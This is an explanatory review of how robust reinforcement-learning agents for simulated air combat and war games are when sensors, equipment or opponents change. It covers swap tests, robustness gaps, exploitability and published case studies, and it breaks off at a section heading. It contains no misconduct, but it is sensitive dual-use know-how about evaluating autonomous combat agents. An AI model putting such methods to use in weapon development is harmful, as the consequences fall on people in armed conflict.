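# Robustness of reinforcement-learning agents in simulated combat when sensors and opponents change

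## Trained policies and what can change after training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Researchers use it to train agents for simulated combat that fly a fighter aircraft, steer a drone towards an intruder, or command units in a war game. Training produces a policy, the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. In most current work, this policy is a neural network. An agent is robust to the degree that its policy still works when the sensors, the equipment or the enemy differ from those in the simulator.

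Pilot training has often been the main reason for developing learned policies for air combat. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, observe that computer-controlled opponents in today's training simulators behave predictably, so instructors have to control much of what they do manually. The survey also lists unmanned combat aircraft, mission planning and the search for new tactics as applications. Another is drone defence, and *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains net-carrying drones against a target that learns to escape them. Policy failures are more serious in an unmanned aircraft, which can be lost, than in a training simulator, where they waste an instructor's time.

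### How a combat agent is made

The agent trains in a simulator, one fight (an "episode") after another. At each step, the simulator gives the agent an observation, which may be incomplete, late or wrong. The agent returns an action, and the simulator moves the world forward and returns a reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, gives later rewards less weight. A common choice is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change the policy.

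A duel beyond visual range (BVR) illustrates these terms. In BVR combat, aircraft find each other by radar or other sensors and fight with missiles at distances of up to about 100 km. *BVR Gym* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024) presents an open simulator in which two F-16s, each carrying two missiles, fight for at most 16 minutes. The agent's observation consists of eleven numbers that cover the geometry between the two aircraft, the speed and altitude of each, the agent's own heading and, once the enemy has fired, the missile's launch point. The observation leaves out the missile's current position because a real radar would struggle to track such a small object at long range.

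The agent can set its heading, altitude and throttle, and can fire. An autopilot controls roll and pitch. The reward is 0 until the fight ends, then +1 if the agent has shot down the enemy and −1 if it has been shot down, hit the ground or run out of time. The enemy follows a behaviour tree, a hand-written hierarchy of checks and manoeuvres, which prioritises evading missiles over attacking. To make learning practical, Scukins and colleagues let the agent decide only once every ten seconds (at most 96 decisions a fight), fired its missiles automatically when launch conditions were met, and started every fight from the same positions. The untrained agent lost consistently, but by the end of training it won more fights than it lost.

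The amount of computation needed for training varies widely. Learning to evade missiles in BVR Gym took about a day on a desktop computer. Pierron and Lahire (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, cite a close-range F-16 agent whose manoeuvring policies took nearly a month to train on a cloud computer with 64 processors. Sun and Tan (2026), in *BVR Sim*, trained pairs of aircraft for about 22.5 million steps. At 0.4 seconds per step, as in the simulator's benchmark scenarios, this would be about 104 days of continuous simulated flight.

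After training, the developers freeze the policy, which means it no longer learns while someone tests or uses it. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for doing this. Learning in service is often unsafe and needs too much experience, and developers would have to repeat any costly verification or audit after each update. However, a frozen policy keeps any shortcomings it had when training stopped.

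### Training opponents

A behaviour tree never changes, so an agent that trains against one tree may learn little beyond how to fight that tree. Self-play, in which an agent fights current or earlier copies of itself, supplies opponents that improve along with the agent. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a version in which one side stays frozen while the other adapts to it, and then they swap. A known problem is that each side overfits to its current opponent and forgets how to beat older ones. Fictitious self-play counters this by having the agent learn a best response to the whole mixture of past opponents (the policy that does best against that mixture). Many of those opponents are too weak or too strong for the agent to learn from, so a prioritised variant picks the more challenging ones more often.

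A league uses a varied population of agents as training opponents. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws opponents three times in four from earlier copies of the learner, of which about 55 accumulate over training. Otherwise it draws them from a pool of 20 fixed policies, four of which learned only to set fast lap times and ignore rivals. The pool is included because copies of one agent share its tendencies. In air combat, *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents first against an aircraft flying to random points, then against one that targets the agent, then through self-play, and finally in a league with a random opponent in each episode.

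Whether a league is worth the extra computation depends on the game. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports top-level play in a strategy game from training only against the current policy, without a pool of past opponents. However, this result covers playing strength under fixed rules, and a combat agent may face different rules after training.

### Three replaceable parts

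The duel can be modeled as a partially observed game. At step $t$, the true situation is a state $s_t$, which includes positions, speeds, and any missiles in the air. The agent never observes $s_t$ directly. Each step runs as follows.

1. The sensor model $O$ turns the true state into the agent's observation $o_t$.
2. The agent's policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$ from the observations so far.
3. The opponent's policy $\mu$ picks its own action $b_t$ from what its sensors provide.
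4. The model of aircraft and weapons, $P$, produces the next state $s_{t+1}$ from $s_t$, $a_t$ and $b_t$.

The conditions of a fight are then the triple $c = (O, P, \mu)$. $P$ includes the threat model, which is the simulator's description of the ranges, speeds, locations and numbers of enemy weapons and equipment. A mismatch is any difference between the training conditions and those of testing or use. A swap test reruns the frozen policy with one component of the triple replaced. It replaces only one because a drop in results after changing both the radar and the enemy would have no clear cause. A held-out condition is a replacement used in testing but never in training.

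Several simulators now support this directly. BVR Sim sets aircraft type, radar, weapons and scripted opponent separately for each unit. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark of more than 60 tasks outside combat, disturbs observations, actions, rewards and dynamics separately. League training by itself varies only $\mu$, so every member of the league fights under the same $O$ and $P$ unless the designers vary those too.

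Changing an agent's sensors in simulation reveals little if the simulator barely models them, which is often the case. In Pierron and Lahire's comparison of 22 studies, 11 use no radar model. BVR Gym is among them, since it assumes that the agent always has the enemy's position, free of interference. Most work with WUKONG, a closed Chinese simulator, gives the agent a perfect view of the enemy and uses radar only for lock-on and missile guidance. Some studies in the survey model radar more carefully. One close-range study uses a forward-facing radar whose error grows with distance, and another cuts radar off at 20 nautical miles and outside a cone. Detailed modelling is difficult because the performance of military radars is typically classified.

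Sun and Tan list electronic warfare, the jamming and deception of sensors, as incomplete in BVR Sim, along with communications, terrain that blocks the radar's view, weather and detailed countermeasures. A tester can shorten a simulated radar's range or add noise to its readings, but cannot add a jammer that the simulator has no code for. A policy may therefore pass every sensor test available in such a simulator without ever being tested against jamming.

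### The robustness gap

Let $J(\pi; c)$ be the expected result of policy $\pi$ under conditions $c$. With the duel's reward and no discounting, $J = 2w - 1$, where $w$ is the probability that the agent shoots the enemy down. The robustness gap for a change from training conditions $c$ to new conditions $c'$ is

$$\text{gap} = J(\pi; c) - J(\pi; c').$$

Kirk and colleagues define the same difference for averages over sets of conditions and warn against relying on it. A random policy is likely to have a difference of zero because it is equally bad everywhere. The new conditions may also be harder or easier for any agent, and this effect can be large. In BVR Sim, a scripted agent, which had learned nothing, won 44.31% of its fights in an F-22 and 3.82% in an F-15 against a fixed rule opponent.

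A reference separates difficulty from mismatch. Let $\pi'$ be a policy trained for the new conditions. Then

$$\text{gap} = [J(\pi; c) - J(\pi'; c')] + [J(\pi'; c') - J(\pi; c')].$$

The first bracket is the change in difficulty, and the second is the mismatch, meaning the performance lost by training for the wrong conditions. Suppose that halving the radar's range takes the duelling agent from 70% wins to 50%, so that $J$ falls from 0.4 to 0. If a specialist trained with the short radar wins 54% ($J = 0.08$), then 0.32 of the gap is difficulty and 0.08 is mismatch. If the specialist wins 68%, difficulty accounts for 0.04 and mismatch for 0.36, and retraining would recover nearly all of the loss. The gap can even be negative while mismatch is large. For example, the old policy might rise to 75% against slower enemy missiles, which would look like robustness if we didn't know that a specialist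 wins 95%.

*Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this second quantity, which it calls "generalization regret", and substitutes policies trained directly in the test environment for the best possible one. Nobody knows the best policy for a realistic duel, so a substitute is necessary. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) uses benchmark tasks where the optimum is known. It divides a policy's excess cost over the optimal policy by the size of the optimal cost, so a perfect policy scores exactly zero.

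A specialist's performance is an imperfect standard for judging a general policy because it can be too high or too low. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a proof that for some families of environments no learner can find a policy that is optimal in each of them, so a general policy may fall short of the specialist even when nothing is wrong with its training. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) found that a policy trained on varied environments sometimes did better in a fixed environment than a policy trained only on that environment, apparently because the variety made learning more stable.

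A scripted agent is an easier baseline to produce, and it can still change a test's conclusion. *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that defend a simulated computer network. A simple hand-written rule did best when there were no false or missed alerts, but one of the trained defenders did best when alerts were noisy. A tester who tracked only the trained defender's results would have missed this reversal.

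### Chance, fixed changes and adapting enemies

Part of any measured gap is due to chance. Over $n$ independent fights, the standard error of a win rate $w$ is $\sqrt{w(1-w)/n}$. At $w = 0.5$, this is 5 percentage points for 100 fights and 1.6 points for 960, the number Sun and Tan flew per aircraft. Training is also random. When Packer and colleagues repeated their experiments five times, PPO's average success rate under varied conditions was 70.57%, with a standard deviation of 6.67 points between runs. A difference of a few points between two policies may therefore reflect variation between training runs, and checking this requires more training runs rather than more test fights.

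The error from a systematic change does not average out over repeated fights. If the enemy's missile flies 20 km farther than the threat model assumed, every fight contains the same error. But the missile's range does not depend on which policy it is used against.

An opponent who adapts deliberately chooses $\mu$ in response to $\pi$. The relevant quantity is then the minimum of $J$ over all the policies the opponent could adopt. Exploitability measures how far that minimum lies below the value of the game, which is the result that best play guarantees. Good results against a hundred held-out opponents do not establish a lower bound on that minimum. Much of the research on generalisation leaves this case out. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) explicitly excludes adversarially chosen test environments, and Kirk and colleagues exclude multi-agent work. They concede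 that one could treat other players mathematically as part of the environment, which is reasonable if the opponent's policy is fixed but not if the opponent is studying the agent.

### Three regimes of evaluation

Test conditions can be the same as in training, new samples from the range used in training, or outside that range. Packer and colleagues compared these three cases on six standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. For "default", they kept the physics fixed in training and testing. For "interpolation", they drew the physics for both from one range, such as 0.75 to 1.25 for a pendulum's length. "Extrapolation" combined several tests on conditions absent from training, including pendulum lengths of 0.5 to 0.75 and 1.25 to 1.5. Averaged over the tasks, PPO policies trained for 15,000 episodes succeeded in 78% of test episodes for default, 71% for interpolation and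 48% for extrapolation.

Results varied widely around the averages. On a one-legged hopping robot, the three figures for PPO were 86%, 40% and 10%, while another algorithm balanced the pole in 100% of tests inside the range and scored 94% for extrapolation. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on fixed physics would struggle in the middle regime and fail in the outer one. The order of the results is therefore better evidence than the size of the drops. None of these tasks has an opponent.

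BVR Gym's duel has a single starting position and a single behaviour tree, so it belongs entirely to the first regime, and its win rate is evidence about those conditions only. The missile-evasion exercise in the same simulator draws the firing distance from 40 to 80 km, so a missile fired from 63 km is a new sample from the training range, while one fired from 30 km is outside it. Different parts of the same fight can fall into different regimes. For example, the 63 km shot may come from an enemy whose tactics did not appear in training.

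## What theory says a mismatch can cost

Developers may know how much a new sensor or opponent differs from the training version before they test the policy with it. They can then use a basic result in probability to calculate an upper limit on how much the win rate can change. This limit is loose for long fights and uninformative for an opponent with very different tactics, where game theory is more useful.

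### A limit from step-by-step differences

Total variation distance measures how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|.$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no outcome can occur under both. If a radar detects a target on 90% of its scans in training and on 88% in service, the distance is 0.02.

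Suppose the sensor model changes and, in every situation, the old and new distributions of the agent's observation are at most $\varepsilon$ apart. Two fights, one with each sensor model, start from the same position and run side by side.

1. As long as the fights have been identical so far, there is a way to draw the two observations jointly so that they agree with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.
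2. If the observations agree, the frozen policy reacts in the same way in both fights. With the same random numbers behind everything else, the fights stay identical for another step.
3. After $H$ steps, the fights are still identical with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$, and identical fights have the same winner.

The win probabilities $w$ and $w'$ can therefore differ only through fights that have separated:

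$$|w-w'| \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^H \le H\varepsilon.$$

The simpler limit $H\varepsilon$ holds because the chance of separating at some step cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each step. The same argument applies to an opponent whose action distribution changes by at most $\varepsilon$. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced a forerunner of PPO, uses this argument to compare two versions of a learner's own policy.

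A 300-second fight with a decision every 0.4 seconds has $H = 750$ steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the win rate can change by at most $1 - 0.999^{750} \approx 0.53$ (the simpler bound, $H\varepsilon$, gives 0.75). A policy that won 70% of its fights in training could then win anywhere from 17% to 100% under the mismatch. To guarantee a change of no more than 5 percentage points, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.00007.

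Such a small $\varepsilon$ is a very strict requirement because total variation ignores how far apart two readings are. If a radar's range readings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 100 m, shifting every reading by just 25 cm gives $\varepsilon = 0.001$. For a radar with no random error, a shift of any size gives $\varepsilon = 1$, because no reading is possible under both models.

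No tighter limit is possible if $\varepsilon$ and $H$ are all we know. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, studied the related question of how wrong a policy's predicted reward can be when the model of its environment is slightly off. They constructed a case that reaches their limit exactly. In one environment the agent earns a reward at every step, and in the other it has a small chance at each step of permanently entering a state that gives no reward. The combat equivalent is a policy that always wins in training but flies into the ground whenever it receives a certain rare sensor reading. If the new sensor produces that reading on one step in a thousand, the win rate drops from 100% to 47%.

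The bound assumes that every fight whose course changes turns from a win into a loss. Few policies are this fragile, so the bound usually overstates the harm. Correct readings often follow a wrong one, many of the changed fights still end the same way, and some losses become wins. A policy that ignores a sensor is unaffected when that sensor changes.

The limit is more informative if we count differences only in the states the policy visits. Lev-Yehudi, Barenboim and Indelman (2023), in *Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, did this for a robot that plans with a sensor model that needs less computation than the one it navigates with. They add up the expected distance between the two models over those states, weighting each term by the reward still at stake. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*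 (2026) uses a similar sum for changes in the dynamics.

For example, suppose two radars differ by 0.01, but only beyond 60 km, where the agent spends an average of 5 of its 750 steps. The limit is then $5 \times 0.01 = 0.05$. Applying $\varepsilon = 0.01$ to all 750 steps would give a limit of almost 1. A tester could count the steps beyond 60 km in simulated fights and measure the difference between the two radars in a laboratory.

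None of this helps much with a new opponent. If one behaviour tree always turns left where another always turns right, the distance at that step is 1 and the bound allows any result.

### Best response and exploitability

Hold the sensors and equipment fixed, and let $J(\pi;\mu)$ be the agent's expected result against opponent policy $\mu$. The opponent's best response to $\pi$ is the $\mu$ that makes $J$ as small as possible. The value of the game is then

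$$v^* = \max_\pi \min_\mu J(\pi;\mu).$$

The exploitability of a policy is

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^* - \min_\mu J(\pi;\mu).$$

A small game shows how these quantities can differ from an average. The agent has three tactics and may face any one of three opponents, and the table gives its probability of winning.

| Agent's tactic | Opponent 1 | Opponent 2 | Opponent 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
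| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Equal mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that trains only against opponent 2 learns tactic 1 and wins 90% of its fights against that opponent. It wins only 10% against opponent 3 and averages 50% across all three opponents. An agent that secretly picks one of the three tactics before each fight, each with equal probability, wins 50% against every opponent. No policy can guarantee more, because an enemy who chooses among the opponents at random holds every tactic to 50%. The value of the game is therefore 0.5. Tactic 1 has an exploitability of 0.4, and the equal mixture has 0.

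The average alone does not show which agent is brittle and which is safe. Retraining against whichever opponent currently wins does not help either, because the agent cycles through the same tactics. Opponent 3 beats tactic 1, so the agent switches to tactic 2. Opponent 1 beats tactic 2, so it switches to tactic 3. Opponent 2 beats tactic 3, so it returns to tactic 1. Self-play can cycle in the same way unless it keeps past opponents.

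The average also depends on which opponents are in the test pool. If the pool contains opponent 2 three times under slightly different names and the others once each, tactic 1 averages 66% and looks clearly better than the mixture. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to prevent this. It treats the table of results as a game and weights the agents by their role in its solution, so duplicates and weak agents do not bias the score. When *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) applied the method to ten teams of trained agents, three teams received all the weight. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, and B won or drew 71.1% against C, but the three could not be ranked consistently.

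In a larger example, from poker, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*) computed approximate best responses to seven programs that play two-player Texas Hold'em. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750. Each response beat the program it was designed to beat, by between 33 and 2,170. Against other programs the responses mostly lost, and the one that won 2,170 against the weakest program lost to all the others by 305 to 701.

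A player close to the game's equilibrium, and so hard to exploit, beat all seven programs, but it won only 93 against the weakest one. By playing safely, it gave up most of the possible winnings there. Small differences between opponents also mattered. Two of the programs differed only in how long their computation had run, yet the response built for the first won 75 against the second, while the response built for the second won 106.

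In a realistic duel, nobody can compute the exact best response, so testers train an attacker to approximate it. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) computes the best response exactly for smaller games, on the grounds that tests against fixed opponents can reward agents that exploit one opponent's quirks.

### Training for the worst case or the average

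Developers can use the same ideas in training. Let $C$ be a set of conditions that the agent might meet, including its sensors and equipment. In robust optimisation, developers look for the policy with the best worst-case result, $\max_\pi \min_{c \in C} J(\pi;c)$. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a game against a second player who picks the environment. Domain randomisation draws new conditions from a distribution $D$ for each training episode and maximises the average result, $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}[J(\pi;c)]$. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes it as a way to stop a learner from overfitting to one version of the simulator.

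The two methods can select different policies from the same candidates. Suppose a developer has three policies and is unsure whether the radar will have its full range.

| Policy | Wins, full range | Wins, half range | Equal average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 80% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Intermediate | 70% | 45% | 57.5% | 45% |
| Cautious | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

Training with only the full-range radar favours the aggressive policy. Domain randomisation with equal weights favours the intermediate policy, and robust optimisation favours the cautious one. If the radar works as expected, the intermediate policy scores 10 points lower than the aggressive one, and the cautious policy 25 points lower. In practice the loss can be smaller, and varied training can even score higher, as Packer and colleagues found in some fixed environments.

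Both choices depend on the conditions the developer assumes. If the developer expects the half-range radar in only 10% of fights, the aggressive policy has the best average, at 74%. If we add a jammed radar, with which the three policies win 35%, 40% and 30% of fights, the robust choice changes from cautious to intermediate. In the three-tactic game, if the opponents are equally likely, every tactic averages 50%, so the agent has no reason to prefer the safe mixture.

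Memory can reduce the reward an agent loses by hedging. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two possible worlds and two actions, where each action always leads to a reward in one world and never in the other. An agent without memory can do no better than choose at random each time, which earns half of the available reward. The outcome of the first choice reveals which world it is, so an agent that remembers it can choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, that agent earns 99% of the available reward. A frozen policy can do this too if its network retains earlier observations within a fight. But if an agent discovers an enemy missile's true range by failing to evade it, the duel may not allow a second attempt.

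Finding the worst case is difficult. Grand-Clément shows that, for a general set of possible conditions, even checking whether one fixed policy's worst result falls below a given level can be NP-hard, meaning no known method solves all such problems in reasonable time. Researchers therefore often assume that the environment can vary independently in each state, as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) does. This assumption makes the calculation manageable but may be too pessimistic, because it allows a missile to be fast in one situation and agile in the next, while a real missile has one fixed design.

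### Whether to plan for the worst

Military planners considered this question long before reinforcement learning. Haywood (1954), in *Military Decision and Game Theory*, noted that under US doctrine, commanders were to choose the course of action with the best prospects given the enemy's capabilities. He called this doctrine conservative and compared it to game theory using two battle decisions from the Second World War.

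Such caution is more justified for a frozen policy than for a human commander, because an enemy who finds a weakness in the policy can use it in every later fight. Averages are also better suited to natural variation than to an opponent's choices, because an enemy chooses tactics and jamming that work.

However, Davis, Burch and Bowling point out in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength* that the worst case may be very unlikely, and exploitability does not measure how likely it is. Exploitability can also fail to separate good agents from bad ones. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) observe in *Approximate Exploitability* that a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs to find the weakness.

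How much an enemy can learn about the policy also matters. Johanson and colleagues typically used five million recorded hands to model each poker program, although one million still gave reasonable results. No air force will observe a million real duels, but one that obtained a copy of the policy could simulate them. The defender may also have information about the enemy. Ravid (1990), in *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, re-examined Haywood's history using facts that emerged long after the original article and affected its central argument. If the defender reliably knows what the enemy will do, guarding equally against every possible action is wasteful.

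Johanson and colleagues also offer a compromise, which assumes that the opponent follows the expected strategy with probability $p$ and otherwise plays whatever hurts the agent most. At $p = 1$ the solution is a best response to the expected strategy, and at $p = 0$ it is an equilibrium strategy. They found that intermediate values of $p$ greatly reduced exploitability while giving up only a small part of the winnings against the expected opponent. An intermediate value seems a better default for combat agents than either extreme, provided that developers have some evidence that the opponent will play as expected.

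### What the theory takes as given

A robust guarantee covers every condition in $C$ and nothing outside it, but none of these methods can determine which sensors and opponents belong in $C$. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and Jin (2021) proved that a policy trained by domain randomisation can succeed in the real world without any real training data. Their theory represents the simulator as a set of models with adjustable physical parameters such as friction. A wide enough range of friction values will include the true one, but randomisation cannot cover a jammer that is missing from the simulator, because there is no parameter for it to vary.

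Making the set of simulators as large as possible weakens the theoretical guarantee. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), this theory's upper bound on lost performance grows as $N^3 \log N$ with the number $N$ of candidate simulators, so doubling the candidates makes the bound more than eight times looser. The paper instead studies fitting the range to recordings from the real system. This could work for a developer's own radar, which engineers can measure in tests. But recordings of an enemy show only its past equipment and tactics, and the enemy can change both after the policy has been frozen.

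## Tests against unfamiliar opponents

An enemy can change its tactics without changing its aircraft or missiles. Testers measure how a frozen policy copes with such a change by running a swap test, which replaces only the opponent's policy. The test's usefulness depends on how carefully they run the comparison and how much the new opponent actually differs from the old one.

### Running an opponent swap

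Some starting positions heavily favour one aircraft, so the agent should meet the old and new opponents from the same set of starts. This also makes the comparison more precise. Among $n$ starts, let $b$ be the number from which the agent beats only the old opponent, and $c$ the number from which it beats only the new one. The drop in win rate is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is approximately

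$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

For example, an agent might win 340 of 400 fights against the old opponent and 320 of 400 against the new one, a drop of 5 percentage points. If the tester draws separate starts for each opponent, the standard error is 2.7 points, so the drop could be chance. If the tester uses the same starts for both, and the agent wins $b = 30$ of them against only the old opponent and $c = 10$ against only the new one, the standard error is 1.6 points, about a third of the drop.

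Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe an agent they built to fly a simulated F-16 in a competition organised by DARPA, a US defence research agency. They ran each of 50 starting scenarios twice so that the agent flew it from both sides. They also found that the agent's network outputs differed by about one millionth between two types of graphics processor. At 50 decisions per second, this difference was sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss.

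A swap test also needs a result against the original opponent, and an agent that wins often enough for a drop in its win rate to be detectable. A war-game experiment by Ballard (2022), in *Training Intelligent Red Team Agents Via Reinforcement Deep Learning*, shows the problems that arise without them. On a map of hexagons, Ballard trained a blue team to destroy stationary red units, froze the blue policy and trained a red team to beat it. In the test, each blue unit moved at random either 25% or 75% of the time and otherwise followed its learned policy. Ballard repeated the experiment 304 times with different settings and three learning algorithms, running 100 test battles each time. Red won 32% of the battles on average. The share of random moves had no significant effect overall, and Ballard concluded that the red team was "fairly resistant" to changes in blue's strategy.

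This is weak evidence of robustness. Ballard reports no win rate against the unchanged blue team, so we can only compare results against a slightly random blue team and a very random one. In 180 of the 304 repetitions, red won none of its 100 battles, and a win rate of zero cannot fall against a new opponent. Random moves probably also make blue easier to beat, which could hide any harm from the mismatch.

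Ballard does report a large loss for red teams trained with PPO, but this result is doubtful too. It comes from a regression that fits 46 terms to 92 repetitions, and the simple correlation between blue's random moves and these teams' win rate is only 0.04. Ballard also says the red team is highly sensitive to changes in the simulation, such as the number of blue units. But a red team tested against five blue units had also trained against five, so this result measures the difficulty of each setting, not how well a policy copes with a change.

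### Learning one opponent's habits

Han, Cheng and Lv (2024), in *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight*, give a clear example of an agent that came to depend on the habits of its only training opponent. The agent flies an F-16 in close combat and chooses one of eight standard manoeuvres every second. It can shoot down the enemy by keeping it within 1° of its nose, at a distance of 100 to 1,000 m, for a total of one second. The training opponent follows a decision tree that chases the agent unless one of three rules applies:

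- **Protection:** below 1,000 m, the opponent climbs. If it becomes too slow, it flies straight to regain speed.
- **Escape:** if the agent is about to get behind it at close range, the opponent loops upwards or dives away.
- **Yo-yo:** if the opponent is more than 3 km away and approaching at certain angles, it climbs to lose speed or descends to gain it.

Han and colleagues trained ten agents against the full tree, froze the best one, and tested it against every combination of the three rules. They used 400 random starts but do not say whether these were the same for every opponent. The last row of the table shows the training opponent.

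| Protection | Escape | Yo-yo | Agent wins | Agent loses | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | 54.00% | 30.50% | 15.50% |
| yes | – | – | 70.75% | 15.25% | 14.00% |
| – | yes | – | 56.50% | 30.50% | 13.00% |
| – | – | yes | 53.00% | 31.50% | 15.50% |
| – | yes | yes | 55.75% | 31.25% | 13.50% |
| yes | – | yes | 70.00% | 15.25% | 14.75% |
| yes | yes | – | 85.50% | 9.50% | 5.00% |
| yes | yes | yes | 85.75% | 9.25% | 5.00% |

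(The fifth row adds up to 100.5% in the original.)

Removing only the opponent's protection rule reduces the agent's win rate from 86% to 56% and more than triples its losses. With 400 fights per opponent, the standard error of each win rate is at most 2.5 points, so chance cannot explain the difference. The drop is surprising because the rule is meant to stop the opponent from crashing, so an opponent without it should be easier to beat.

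Han and colleagues explain the result with a tactic they call "Dive and Chase". In one fight, the agent spends the first 110 seconds descending, and the opponent follows it down. Near the ground, the protection rule makes the opponent climb whatever the agent is doing, because the tree checks this rule first. The agent then gets behind the climbing aircraft. When the opponent loops to escape, the agent loops too, keeps its advantage and wins after 169 seconds. An opponent without the protection rule does not make this predictable climb.

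The escape rule also helps the agent, but only when the opponent has protection. In that case, adding the rule raises the agent's average win rate across the two yo-yo settings from 70% to 86%, compared with an increase from 54% to 56% without protection, which could be chance. This fits the traced fight, in which the agent exploits the climb and then the loop that follows.

Johanson and colleagues' poker programs overfitted in the same way but more severely: a best response to one program mostly lost to the others. Han and colleagues' agent still won more fights than it lost against every variant. A rise in losses from 9% to 31% is tolerable in a training simulator, but probably not in a real aircraft.

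The experiment does not show how much of the drop is due to mismatch. An opponent that never breaks off to climb may be harder for any agent, and Han and colleagues did not train a specialist against it. They also tested only one of their ten trained agents. The ten had success rates between about 80% and 90% against the full tree, but the other nine may have relied on different habits of the opponent.

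### How different the new opponents are

Han and colleagues test their agent against seven opponents they describe as unseen, but some of these behave almost identically. The aircraft are nearly always within 3 km of each other, so the yo-yo rule rarely applies, and opponents that differ only in this rule produce win rates within 1 percentage point of each other. One of the seven therefore behaves much like the training opponent, and the other six amount to three distinct behaviours. All seven chase the agent in the same way and use the same set of manoeuvres. The agent's average win rate is 64% over the seven opponents, but 60% over the three distinct behaviours.

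Before running any new fights, a tester can check whether a new opponent policy duplicates an old one. The tester can give both policies thousands of situations from recorded fights and count how often their actions differ. If the count is near zero, the new opponent is effectively the same as the old one. A high count is less conclusive because some differences may have no effect on who wins.

Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of opponents in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*. They trained an agent for the video game *Horizon Forbidden West*, in which a human character fights animal-like machines. The agent trained against 19 types of machine, one at a time. The test included three types absent from training and two pairs of familiar machines.

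| Enemy | Relation to training | Agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Thunderjaw | familiar | 0.75 |
| Specter Prime | familiar | 0.93 |
| Stormbird | new type | 0.89 |
| Tremortusk | new type | 0.88 |
| Dreadwing | new type | 0.95 |
| Two Thunderjaws | familiar type, new number | 0.23 |
| Two Specter Primes | familiar type, new number | 0.33 |

The agent did well against all three new types. It won 95% of its fights against the Dreadwing, which can fly, unlike any of the 19 training machines. These results can't settle whether unfamiliar machines are harder than familiar ones, because the training set includes tough machines such as the Thunderjaw and the Specter Prime. A fairer comparison would use familiar and new machines that a specialist finds equally difficult.

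The agent won only a quarter to a third of its fights against two machines at once, although both types were familiar. Its win rates against single machines imply that it would have beaten two Thunderjaws 56% of the time and two Specter Primes 86% of the time if it had fought them one after the other, with full health each time. Two enemies at once are harder for any agent, and Capobianco and colleagues did not train one on pairs, so it is unknown how much of the drop came from the mismatch between training and testing. An agent with this win rate would be a poor choice for most combat tasks, though they describe its performance as competitive.

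Capobianco and colleagues could ask the agent to fight in a particular style, such as with a certain weapon, and scored its compliance from 0 to 1. With a second Thunderjaw, the win rate fell from 0.75 to 0.23, but the compliance score fell only from 0.77 to 0.69. A tester who watched only the agent's behaviour might therefore have missed this weakness.

In air combat, testing an agent against many new opponents one at a time provides little evidence about how it would perform against two at once. A second aircraft also changes the threat model, so testers should report its effect separately from the effect of new tactics.

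### Cross-play matrices

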